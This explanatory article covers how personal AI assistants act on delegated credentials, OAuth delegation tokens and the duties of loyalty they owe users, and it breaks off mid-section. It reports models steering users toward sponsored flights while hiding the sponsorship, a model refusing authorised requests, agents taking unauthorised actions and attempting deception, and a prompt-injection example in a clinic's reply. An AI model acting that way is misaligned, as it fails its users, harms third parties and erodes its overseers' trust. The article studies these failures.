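# Personal assistant agents that act with delegated credentials and negotiate with other agents

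## What a personal assistant agent is and how one is built

A personal assistant agent, or assistant for short, is software that runs errands in one person's name. It books appointments, keeps a calendar, buys things and asks businesses for information, using access the person has given it, for example to an email account or a payment card. The person is the assistant's *principal*, the term in agency law for a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The other party to a booking or purchase is the *counterpart*, which may be a business, a person, or other software with its own principal.

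The most important difference between an assistant and a chatbot is probably that an assistant can act on the user's behalf. If a chatbot gets a clinic's opening hours wrong, the user can still check before setting out, but an assistant with the same wrong hours may already have sent an email or charged a card. The clinic will treat the booking as the user's own act, even if the assistant only acts when prompted. Companies that sell assistants usually emphasize initiative instead. According to Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*, standard chatbots wait for a prompt, while its own assistant can take "proactive action" under the user's direction. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) draws a similar distinction.

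By late 2026 several large companies offered assistants to the public. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate. The announcement promises a better price for a used car or a lower bill but gives no figures for either. Muse is rolling out in the United States and is free for most uses. Google's assistant, Tasks in Gemini (originally Gemini Spark), works across Gmail, Calendar and more than 50 apps from other companies, including OpenTable for restaurant bookings, and is free to adults in six countries. OpenAI announced Dots on September 29, and its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that they can connect to more than 4,000 apps and are rolling out to Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise subscribers. Meta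 modelled Muse on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. OpenClaw is popular with developers but was not yet widely used in September 2026. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) says the same about agents in general.

Suppose a user called Ana asks her assistant to book a physiotherapy session. She wants it within ten days, on a weekday after 16:00, and will pay at most $90. Another agent, whose principal is the clinic, first asks for $110 but would accept as little as $60. Neither side knows the other's limit. Any price between $60 and $90 would leave both Ana and the clinic better off than no booking, but the clinic's opening price is above Ana's limit.

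### From a language model to an agent

The assistant is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. By itself, the model produces only text, so if Ana asked it to book her session, it could write an email to the clinic but could not send it. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam explain in *From model to agent* that prompting gives access only to what the model learned in training, whereas a model with a computer to work on can also run services and request fresh data.

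The model reaches that computer through *tool calls*. Developers give the model a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the values it needs. The model can then write a line such as `find_free_slots(days=10, weekdays_only=true, earliest="16:00")`. Ordinary software recognises the format, runs the search on Ana's calendar and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The software can also refuse the call, because the model has no direct access to the calendar. The model responds with another call or a message to Ana. A *language-model agent* is a model running in this loop, together with the software around it.

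The model usually decides when to end the loop. According to OpenAI, its Computer-Using Agent, an early system that clicked and typed its way through web pages, continued until it judged the task complete or needed the user. If an assistant wrongly judges a task complete, it can stop too soon. It might tell Ana that she has an appointment when the clinic's form never went through.

### One request, part by part

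When Ana sends her request, the software first gathers text for the model, including her message, the standing instructions from the assistant's maker and any relevant notes from *memory*. Memory is a store outside the model, and the model itself retains nothing between conversations. In Meta's example, Muse can recall dinner guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. The user can also tell it to forget particular facts. For Ana, memory might supply the name of the clinic, but it might also supply an outdated preference, which is one reason to let users see and delete what the assistant has stored.

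The model then works through *connections* to outside services. Some services offer an interface made for programs, and the Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting to them. Google's assistant uses it to operate services that Google does not own, according to Tom's Guide's *Google unveils Gemini Spark*. Where no such interface exists, the assistant can open a browser and use the website much as a person would. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* describes two browsers that Google's assistant can use. One is the user's own Chrome, which has access to every site where the user has signed in but works only while the device is awake. The other runs on a remote computer and continues after the user closes the laptop. In Ana's case, the assistant needs one connection to read her calendar and another to exchange messages with the clinic's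 agent.

Most services require proof that the assistant may act for Ana. The *credential store* holds that proof, which may be a password or an access token, a short-lived piece of data that a service accepts in place of a password. Companies disagree about how much the assistant should handle. Meta's Muse puts the secrets in secure storage, and the agent can use them without seeing them. For payments, a wallet from Stripe generates a card number that works once. This lets a booking go through while Ana is at work. Google's assistant can use logins saved in Chrome if the user permits it, but it hands the job back to the user more often than Muse does. It pauses and asks the user to take over the browser and type in the password or card details, which Google warns users not to enter in the task conversation. This keeps more of the secrets from the assistant, but the booking may wait until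 Ana picks up her phone. Some access still remains after the visit, because Google's remote browser saves the cookies that keep a user signed in until the user or Google deletes them.

Before anything leaves the system, a *rule checker* compares it with the limits that Ana has set. If the model tried to accept the clinic's opening price of 110, the checker would stop the message because the price is above her limit of 90. The model has already read Ana's instructions, but it can still make mistakes. It is also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which a language model wrongly treats text in a message or web page as an instruction. The clinic's replies reach the model as text, just as Ana's request did, and one of them could contain a hidden instruction to forward her emails. Google lists this among the risks of its assistant.

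A checker is of little use if the agent can switch it off. In guidance on agents shared by many people in a company, Microsoft warns that a control within the agent's reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed", and recommends placing enforcement outside the environment where the agent works. Muse follows the same idea with a separate program called the Sentinel. Both run on the same virtual machine (software that imitates a whole computer), but the system keeps them apart, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. Anthropic's developer documentation compares several ways to isolate an agent. It rates a light "sandbox", which uses the operating system to restrict file and network access, as good, with very low overhead. It rates virtual machines as excellent if set up correctly, but they slow the system down more.

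Some actions that the rules allow still need Ana's consent. For these, the assistant shows an *approval screen* with the clinic, the time and the price, and waits for her answer. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Google's assistant also asks before it changes the user's data or submits a web form. Approval screens don't help much if the user taps "yes" without reading them, and Google says its safeguards do not replace supervision. Google also warns that if a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action.

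The last part is the *log*, a record of what the assistant did. Meta promises a complete audit trail of past and planned actions. Google's assistant has a panel beside the conversation that shows completed, current and upcoming steps, and the files the assistant has read or changed. If the clinic later charges Ana $110, she would check the log for the price her assistant accepted.

### Which parts are ordinary code

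Most parts of an assistant combine ordinary code with a model. The code does the same thing every time, and a programmer can test it against a written rule, but the model's output varies, and nobody can list in advance everything it might do with an unfamiliar message.

| Part | What ordinary code can do | What depends on a model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its loop | Pass text in, recognise tool calls, return results | Understanding the request, choosing the next step, wording messages, deciding when to stop |
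| Memory | Store, find and delete notes | Which facts to keep and which of them matter now |
| Connections | Carry out a call and report errors | Which service to use and what to send it |
| Credential store | Attach a secret to an outgoing request | Nothing about the secret itself, if the model never sees it |
| Rule checker | Compare a price, a date or a recipient with a limit | Any rule that needs interpretation |
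| Approval screen | Hold an action until the user answers | The summary on the screen, if a model writes it |
| Log | Record each call and its result | Any explanation of why the assistant made the call |

The rule checker is hard to build because some conditions are difficult to write as code. Three of Ana's are easy: the price, the ten-day window and the weekday after 16:00. But suppose she also tells the assistant not to give the clinic more medical detail than it needs. Comparing numbers can't determine whether a sentence about her knee reveals too much, so a designer must either put a second model in the checker or send the message to Ana for approval. Meta calls the Sentinel an agent, which suggests that a model does at least some of its checking. A second model can catch the first one's errors, but it can also be wrong, and a cleverly written message might mislead both.

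The strongest protections are therefore those a designer can reduce to a simple comparison. A $90 limit enforced in code holds however persuasive the clinic's agent is, while an instruction telling the model to stay under $90 will probably work most of the time.

### Where the idea came from

"The Semantic Web", a 2001 *Scientific American* article by Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila, opens with an errand like Ana's. A brother and sister, Pete and Lucy, have a mother who needs physical therapy sessions. Lucy's agent gets the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated providers near her mother's home that the insurance covers, and tries to match their free appointments with the siblings' calendars. Pete dislikes the result because the hospital is across town and he would be driving back in rush hour. He has his own agent search again with stricter preferences,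 and Lucy's agent helps by passing on access certificates and the data it has already sorted.

Berners-Lee and his colleagues expected this to work because websites would label their contents in a form that simple programs could process. Today's assistants rely much more on models that can read ordinary pages and messages. In the story, the providers' agents also supply their free times without any bargaining over price. Lucy's agent trusts Pete's completely for this task, which is reasonable because the siblings want the same thing for their mother.

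In "Deals among Rational Agents" (1985), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth observed that most work on groups of artificial agents assumed the agents had compatible goals and would freely help one another. They called this the benevolent agent assumption and dropped it. In their model, each agent has its own payoff for every combination of the agents' actions, and the agents can offer each other binding deals. Agents can still cooperate, but each accepts a deal only because it improves its own payoff.

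"Benevolent" can mean two things here. It can mean goodwill towards one's own user, as when Ana's assistant tries to get what is good for her and does not steer her towards a clinic that pays the assistant's maker a commission. It can also mean willingness to help other agents, as Lucy's agent helped Pete's. Rosenschein and Genesereth gave up only the second kind, so their argument is no reason for an assistant to care less about its own user.

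Missing this distinction could cost Ana up to $30. A model that is generally helpful to whoever writes to it might answer truthfully when the clinic's agent asks for her maximum, which is $90. The clinic's agent could then hold out for that amount, although it would have taken $60. The clinic's agent does nothing unusual by opening at $110, because it is serving its own principal.

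## What the assistant owes its user

Ana won't read every message her assistant exchanges with the clinic's agent. If she had time for that, she could book the session herself. So she has to trust the assistant. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. In its model, trust depends partly on a person's general readiness to trust and partly on how much ability, benevolence and integrity the person sees in the other.

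Ability is skill in a particular domain, so an assistant that manages a calendar well may still bargain badly. Benevolence is wanting to do good for the person who places the trust, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. Consistency isn't enough, since a company that always put profit first would be consistent too. Each quality can be present without the others. Mayer and colleagues describe a well-meaning mentor who could seriously damage a junior colleague's career by not knowing whom in the company to tell about what.

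The model describes how trustworthy people seem, but Ana needs to know how trustworthy her assistant actually is. Benevolence is the hardest quality to check because it is a motive, and it isn't clear that software has motives. A tester can still check what the assistant does when Ana's interests and someone else's diverge. Suppose two clinics suit her equally well, but one charges $70 and the other charges $85 and pays a commission to the provider, the company that supplies the assistant. If the assistant books the $85 session, then even if its messages are friendly, it has failed her.

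### The duties of human representatives

Lawyers, brokers and estate agents also act for people who can't watch them, and the law deals with this mostly through duties of conduct. The standard American summary of these duties is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). *Disloyal Agents* (DeMott, 2007), by the Restatement's chief drafter, separates duties of performance from duties of loyalty. The duties of performance include *care*, the competence and diligence normal for agents doing similar work, which some benchmarks now score as "due diligence". They also include staying within one's authority, passing on relevant facts and *obedience* to lawful instructions. The principal can give new instructions at any time, even after agreeing not to. If Ana writes "stop, I've found somewhere else" during the bargaining, her assistant has to stop.

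*Loyalty* means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. An agent may not accept a material benefit from a third party for work done on the principal's behalf, or act for the other side in the same transaction. Loyalty also includes *confidentiality*, which means an agent may not use or pass on the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or anyone else's.

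These rules apply even when the principal seems to lose nothing. DeMott discusses a case in which a racehorse's owner hires a jockey for $500. A gambler who has bet on the horse secretly promises the jockey another $5,000 for a win, and the horse wins. The jockey has still breached the duty of loyalty. The owner may have wanted to spare the horse for later races, and the gambler's promise could affect how the jockey understood the owner's instructions. By the same reasoning, an assistant that secretly took a commission from Ana's clinic would be disloyal even if the clinic turned out to be good.

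The principal can consent to such a payment. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the agent must first disclose every fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. The consent must also concern a specific transaction or an expected type of transaction. Terms of service saying only that the provider "may receive compensation from partners" would probably not meet that standard.

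### The provider's conflicts of interest

The provider may earn money from advertising, commissions or its own products. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example in which a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and at $450 but buys at $450 because its company has a deal with that seller. The user stays within budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A spending limit can also tempt a provider to keep whatever is left under it. DeMott recounts that in 1926 an estate agent in Nebraska sold a law professor a house for $500 more than the owner's minimum and kept the difference. Ana's provider could similarly settle with the clinic at $70 and charge her the full $90 her limit allows.

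Amazon's Buy for Me feature, introduced in April 2025, can buy products from competing websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Its successor, Alexa for Shopping, also draws on the customer's shopping history. This is convenient, but as Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, Amazon benefits from keeping customers in its app and collecting data on what they buy elsewhere. It could also steer them towards its advertisers. The brief doesn't show that Amazon does this, but criticizes it for leaving customers unable to tell, because it doesn't explain how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others.

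*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models acting as flight-booking assistants handled a conflict between the booking company's interests and the customer's. The instructions suggested, without insisting, that the model favour airlines that paid the company a commission. When a simulated customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's preference for a particular brand would not distort the results.

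Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. The models recommended it to customers who seemed well off 64% of the time, and to those who seemed poor 49% of the time. Even when the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the sponsored one in 21% of trials on average.

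Wu and colleagues also tried to separate a model's default preference from its response to the money at stake. They fitted this equation to its choices:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β · (c − s)/w + γ · r · s)

Here *c* is the price of the cheaper flight, *s* the price of the sponsored one, *w* the customer's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A high α means the model favours the sponsor by default, a high β means it takes account of the extra cost to the customer, and a high γ means it responds to the size of the commission. Almost all models had a moderate to high α, and most responded to the customer's cost, but they responded less consistently to the commission. A suggestion in the instructions often seems to have been enough to make a model favour the sponsor, whatever the sponsor paid. Some models, though, chose the sponsor so often that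 a larger commission could make little difference.

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so 88% of the time. When the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and they left out its price 21% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight's features, so an honesty test that checked only for false statements would have missed these omissions.

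The customers were simulated and the models date from 2025 or earlier, but the differences between models suggest that developers can reduce the problem. In a further test, a customer in financial trouble asked for advice, and the instructions promoted payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended them in at most 1% of trials, while every other model tested did so in more than 60%.

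Real people are easy to steer too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) marked a random fifth of a Kindle catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a title to keep.

| How participants chose a book | Share who picked a sponsored title |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored titles near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that lists sponsored titles first and describes them neutrally | 26.8% |
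| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference, so disclosure may not solve the problem. Participants who used a chatbot were also more satisfied than those who used the search page, so people can be satisfied with an assistant that doesn't serve their interests. Since Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, these were probably no worse than the others on average. The experiment therefore measures how far people can be steered but provides little evidence of how much this harms them.

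Users do have one simple defence, a short extra request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated a set of advertising experiments on twelve models and found that such a request removed the preference for sponsored products in every one. The paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that still needs attention from policymakers. The request also helps only people who know to make it and read the answer, and Ana, who asked for a booking, may never see a comparison.

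A provider could also influence the choice earlier, through the questions its assistant asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this in a simulation where the part that recommends products has no information about sponsors. If the sponsoring clinic is the one nearest Ana's home, her assistant might ask how far she is willing to travel but not whether she wants a knee specialist. The recommendation would follow from her truthful answer, so nothing in the log would look dishonest, but she would still get the wrong clinic.

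An assistant can make a bad choice without having a conflict of interest. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that a product's position on the page strongly influences what shopping agents choose. Removing commissions would not fix this failure of care.

### Should the law make providers loyal?

A *fiduciary* is someone with a legal duty to put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. Smith and colleagues want to place this duty on the companies that develop and deploy assistants rather than on the software, which has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. They doubt that courts would extend existing agency law to these companies, so they ask Congress to legislate, starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance. It isn't clear whether Ana's errand would count as healthcare or as ordinary shopping.

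Under their proposal, a company would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the assistant, and it could not steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. It would need informed consent to use data from an errand for anything else, including advertising and model training. It would also need the user's approval before the assistant took certain high-stakes actions. The closest proposal in Congress is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which he proposed in June 2026 and which was still a discussion draft in August. It would forbid agents to benefit the provider to the user's detriment.

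The Loyal Agents project is trying to make progress without waiting for a new law. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* page describes it as joint research and prototyping with the Innovation Lab of Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. The partners plan a neutral rating service for agents. The Stanford lab also promises a handbook on care and loyalty, and research on trustmarks that consumers would understand. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa attended the project's second workshop, according to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*.

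Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted duties of loyalty or care. He proposes writing limited duties into the contract between the user and the company that offers the assistant. For loyalty, the company would promise not to let vendor payments influence a recommendation without disclosing it. Greenwood accepts that full exposure to agency law might be commercially unworkable, but he points out that companies selling software to law firms already agree to act as a firm's confidential agent, because lawyers could otherwise lose the legal protection for what their clients tell them.

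Greenwood then gave such a contract to GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and tested it in 47 scenarios. A second model judged that GPT-4o mini met its duties in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. In some of the failures, it refused requests that the user had authorised. It passed all three scenarios that tested whether a vendor's payment would sway it, but three scenarios are too few to show much about loyalty.

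Most of the duty of loyalty doesn't depend on knowing exactly what a user's interests are, though one objection to fiduciary duties is that nobody can say. A regulator can check whether Ana's assistant took a secret commission without knowing what is good for her. Other decisions do depend on her preferences. She cares about price and her knee, and perhaps about not having to talk much, and she may not know how she would trade these off. DeMott argues that only the principal can judge how best to serve the principal's interests, which is a reason for the assistant to give Ana the facts and let her decide.

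The objection that an assistant has several principals is harder to answer. It takes instructions from its provider as well as from Ana, and the provider has shareholders. Wu and colleagues warn that methods for aligning a model with a single principal can fail when it serves several. Smith and colleagues reply that healthcare and financial companies already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders. The law allows one agent to act for both sides of a deal if it tells both and treats them fairly.

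Disclosure can't always make such an arrangement acceptable, though. In an English case that DeMott describes, a firm of solicitors acted for both the seller and the buyer of a site. The buyer had recently left prison after a fraud conviction. The firm had a duty to tell the seller this and a duty to the buyer to keep it confidential, so it could not be loyal to both. A company that ran both Ana's assistant and the clinic's agent would have a similar problem if one system stored both the $90 that she would pay and the $60 that the clinic would accept. Keeping the two agents' information separate would be safer.

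Enforcement is the weakest point of the proposals. If Ana overpays by $15 because of a hidden commission, she probably won't notice, and she certainly won't sue. Smith and colleagues concede that private lawsuits are not enough, and want providers to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Such reports would help when an assistant deletes someone's email, but a provider is unlikely to report steering that it profits from. Testing seems more promising. An auditor could send the same request thousands of times, with and without a sponsor, and compare the recommendations to find a pattern that no single customer could see.

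### When duties conflict

Ana will sometimes ask for something that is not good for her. Suppose the clinic's website advises anyone with a swollen knee to see a doctor before starting physiotherapy, and Ana has mentioned swelling. Care requires the assistant to tell her about the advice. If she still wants the session, obedience requires the assistant to book it, since the request is lawful and the decision is hers. The assistant should not book a doctor's appointment instead without telling her. Refusing is not always the cautious option either, because it leaves Ana without an appointment.

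Loyalty to Ana can also conflict with honesty towards the clinic. Her assistant may keep her $90 limit private, but it should not invent a rival offer of $65. An agent's duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions, and LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals* also excludes unethical ones. Ana has a selfish reason to want her assistant to be honest with the clinic, too. Mayer and colleagues imagine a manager who treats one employee well but is dishonest with others, and ask whether that employee could avoid wondering when the manager will betray them. If the assistant lies to the clinic whenever lying pays, Ana has less reason to believe what it tells her. Allowing it to withhold information but not make false statements could sometimes cost her a few dollars, which seems reasonable.

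Other people can lose out too. Ana might tell her assistant to book a slot at each of five clinics and cancel four of them on the last evening. That may well be legal, but four other patients would miss an appointment they could have had. The assistant's loyalty doesn't protect them, since it is owed only to the principal. The assistant's provider has to set its own limit, and it has good reason to, because clinics would soon demand deposits if thousands of assistants did this. Agents can also harm strangers without being told to. In UK AI Security Institute tests that Smith and colleagues cite, agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 cases, including some attempts to deceive real people.

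### The duties in Ana's booking

A tester with access to the assistant's messages and log could look for the following behaviour.

| Duty | What the assistant should do | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Compare several clinics, and check that the chosen one has recorded the booking | Taking the first clinic on the page |
| Loyalty | Recommend the same clinic whether or not one of them pays the provider | Choosing the $85 clinic over an equally good one at $70 because of a commission |
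| Confidentiality | Keep her $90 limit private, and share only the medical details the booking needs | Forwarding her doctor's whole letter |
| Obedience | Book a weekday after 16:00, within ten days and for at most $90, and stop if she says so | Booking 15:00 because it is cheaper |
| Disclosure to Ana | Tell her about any commission, and about facts that might change her mind | Leaving out the clinic's advice on swollen knees |
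| Honesty to the clinic | Decline to answer when necessary, but say nothing false | Inventing a rival offer of $65 |

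## Giving the assistant its own credentials

Ana's assistant has to read her calendar to find a free afternoon, and it has to prove to the clinic's booking system that it acts for her. She could give it her passwords, let it use a browser where she is already signed in, or have each service issue a *delegated credential*, which is digital proof that she has allowed this assistant to do certain things in her name.

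Sharing a password is the easiest of these and the least safe. To the service, every sign-in looks like Ana's. A thief who gets the password can do anything Ana can, and may lock her out by changing it. She can withdraw the assistant's access only by changing the password, which also cuts off anything else that uses it. In *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, Deville reports that Andor Kesselman, who co-chairs a working group on AI agents, compares shared credentials to a car key that passes from one borrower to the next. After a crash, nobody can prove who was driving, and the owner is still accountable. Deville estimates that a company with 100 employees who use Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini might run 3,000 agents a day. If the agents all used their owners' accounts, they would look like only 100 people to outside services.

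Ana can let an agent use her signed-in browser session instead of giving it her password. After she signs in, the website stores a cookie in her browser and treats any request that carries the cookie as hers. The password manager 1Password can also fill in a login form for an agent without showing it the password, though it asks the user to approve each login. In both cases, the service still treats the agent as Ana. A stolen cookie usually works until it expires or she signs out. It gives access to most of her account, although many sites ask for the password again before a sensitive change.

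| | Password | Logged-in browser | Delegated credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the service sees | Ana | Ana's browser | Ana's account, and the assistant as a separate program |
| What a thief gains | The whole account, possibly for good | Most of the account, until the session ends | The actions the credential covers, until it expires |
| What Ana can withdraw | Everything at once, by changing the password | The session, by signing out | This assistant's access alone |

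### The OAuth sign-in flow

Most services that issue delegated credentials use the OAuth 2.0 standard. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who wants an online calendar to read an itinerary from an airline. The calendar needs access even when the person is offline, but it should not need the airline password. In OAuth, the program that requests access is the *client*, and the service that holds the data is the *resource server*. A third party, the *authorization server*, asks the user for consent and issues access tokens.

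An assistant can be a client like any other. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommend the following flow when a user delegates access to an agent. For Ana's calendar it would go like this:

1. The assistant opens a page of the calendar company's authorization server in Ana's browser. The link contains the assistant's identifier and the *scope* it wants, meaning the set of actions and data that the credential will cover.
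2. Ana signs in on that page, preferably with a passkey, which a fake website can't capture. The assistant takes no part in this step.
3. The page shows what the assistant has asked for, and Ana approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the server sends her browser back to the assistant with an *authorization code*.
5. The assistant sends the code directly to the authorization server and proves its own identity. The server replies with an access token.
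6. The assistant attaches the token to its requests. The calendar service checks the token and returns Ana's free times.

The exchange in step 5 guards against theft of the code, which has travelled through a browser where other software might copy it. The server accepts the code only from the client that asked for it. OAuth 2.1, a revision of the standard, adds a further check called PKCE. Before step 1, the assistant picks a random secret and sends the server only its *hash*, a fingerprint that nobody can feasibly turn back into the secret. In step 5 it sends the secret itself, which someone who had intercepted the code would not have.

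These protections are only as good as the scope Ana approves in step 3. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that assistants' connectors requested with those they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations but needed only 32. The extra access allowed it to change and delete emails, although the interface advertised only reading. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) adds that a server can't distinguish one action within a scope from another. If Ana's assistant is allowed to create appointments, a booking at $110 looks as legitimate as one at $70, unless the credential has narrower limits.

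### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

The clinic has its own reasons for knowing whether a request comes from Ana or from software acting for her. If the assistant keeps booking the wrong slots, the clinic may want to block it but still keep Ana as a patient.

*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes *impersonation* from *delegation*. Under impersonation, the clinic receives a token that identifies only Ana, so for practical purposes the clinic is dealing with her. Under delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity, and the token shows that the assistant represents Ana. Developers often call this kind of token an *on-behalf-of token*.

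To get a combined token, the assistant sends the authorization server a token that identifies Ana, a token that identifies itself, and the name of the service where it wants to use the result. The server checks both tokens and decides whether to issue the combined one. If the assistant sends only Ana's token, it can at most get an impersonation token.

A token for Ana's booking might contain the following:

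```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.clinic.example",
  "sub": "patient-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example/agents/ana-7" },
  "aud": "https://booking.clinic.example",
  "scope": "slots.read appointments.create",
  "nbf": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796635800
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, here the clinic's authorization server |
| `sub` | The subject, on whose behalf the request is made: Ana, under her patient number |
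| `act` | The actor, meaning the program making the request: Ana's assistant |
| `aud` | The audience, meaning the only service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | The permitted actions: look up free slots and create appointments |
| `nbf`, `exp` | The times before and after which the token is invalid, in seconds since the start of 1970: here 09:00 and 09:30 UTC on December 7, 2026 |

The issuer would normally also sign the token so that the clinic's booking system can detect changes. The patient number is a small privacy measure. Jones and colleagues advise putting as little personal data as possible into tokens and suggest a pseudonym in some cases. The sample contains no price, so it would not stop the assistant from accepting $110.

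If Ana's assistant passes the job to a specialised scheduling agent, the new token can list the scheduling agent as the actor, with the assistant nested inside as an earlier actor. RFC 8693 provides this way to record the chain, although Deville's statement that OAuth has no concept of such chains is true of the basic protocol. A service must ignore the earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so the record is more useful for investigating mistakes than for preventing them.

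South and colleagues want the user to sign the delegation personally. Their framework builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that many websites use for "sign in with" buttons, and it has three tokens:

- The *user identity token* is the one that OpenID Connect already uses. The company that manages Ana's login signs it, and it contains information about her.
- The *agent identity token* identifies the assistant. It can also describe what the assistant can and can't do.
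- The *delegation token* authorises this assistant to act for Ana. She signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, for example by containing their hashes. It should also have an expiry time or an address where services can check whether she has revoked it, and it can include the scope and a summary of the task.

Ana would first sign in with her identity provider and register the assistant there, perhaps automatically when she set it up. She would then issue the delegation token. The clinic could check that all three tokens were valid and belonged together. It would then know that it was dealing with an AI agent acting for Ana, and what she had allowed the agent to do.

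The description of an agent's abilities in its credentials could matter as much as its name. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's AI agent that logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the whole record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it diagnoses the patient without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent's identity token had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

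### Gaps in the standards

Nine months later, Tobin South edited a broader paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) finds that OAuth works well when an agent doesn't run for long without the user and either stays within one organisation's systems or connects to a consumer's own services. It may fall short when agents work across organisations or on their own for long periods. Ana's booking could involve both, since the clinic is a separate business and the agent may keep bargaining while she is at work.

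The paper found that agents' actions often can't be distinguished from their users', and recommends on-behalf-of tokens. It also found no clear mechanism for reducing permissions each time one agent hands work to another. People with many agents could face thousands of consent requests and start approving them by reflex. OAuth also assumes that one person gives consent. If Ana and her partner shared an assistant but had different permissions, no popular protocol would cover them. Agents that click through web pages bypass the controls, which apply to interfaces made for programs.

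South also warned that companies might each invent their own identity system for agents, with different weaknesses. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, faced a similar problem. Each of its groups was looking at agents through its own specialty, Lombardo writes in *Assembly Required*. Kasselman, Lombardo and four colleagues, who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, responded with a draft that combines existing standards and defines no new protocol. It recommends short-lived credentials and rejects fixed keys that programs keep for months. It also warns that a tap on "approve" in the assistant's own window is not authorization, because the authorization server still has to issue a grant.

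An IETF working group on the identity of software systems has since adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and renamed it, according to a record dated September 9, 2026. The draft is now the group's official starting point, but the group can still change it, and it is not yet a standard.

Standards and proposals differ on where a token should name the agent. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in `client_id`, the field that identifies the program that requested the token, while RFC 8693 uses `act`. A clinic that accepts several companies' assistants may therefore have to look for the agent's name in more than one field. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to represent agents across token types, because existing standards don't define one. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), a July draft from Alibaba, combines several OAuth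 extensions and adds evidence of the user's consent. Both are individual proposals.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization in February 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses. The programme entry for Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, describes a November 10 talk on the feedback and NIST's next steps. Developers can already build on-behalf-of access with existing standards, but they will probably have to agree on the details with each service for some time.

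### Binding a token to a key

An ordinary access token is a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who presents it. If the token for Ana's booking ended up in a log file, whoever found it could use it until 09:30.

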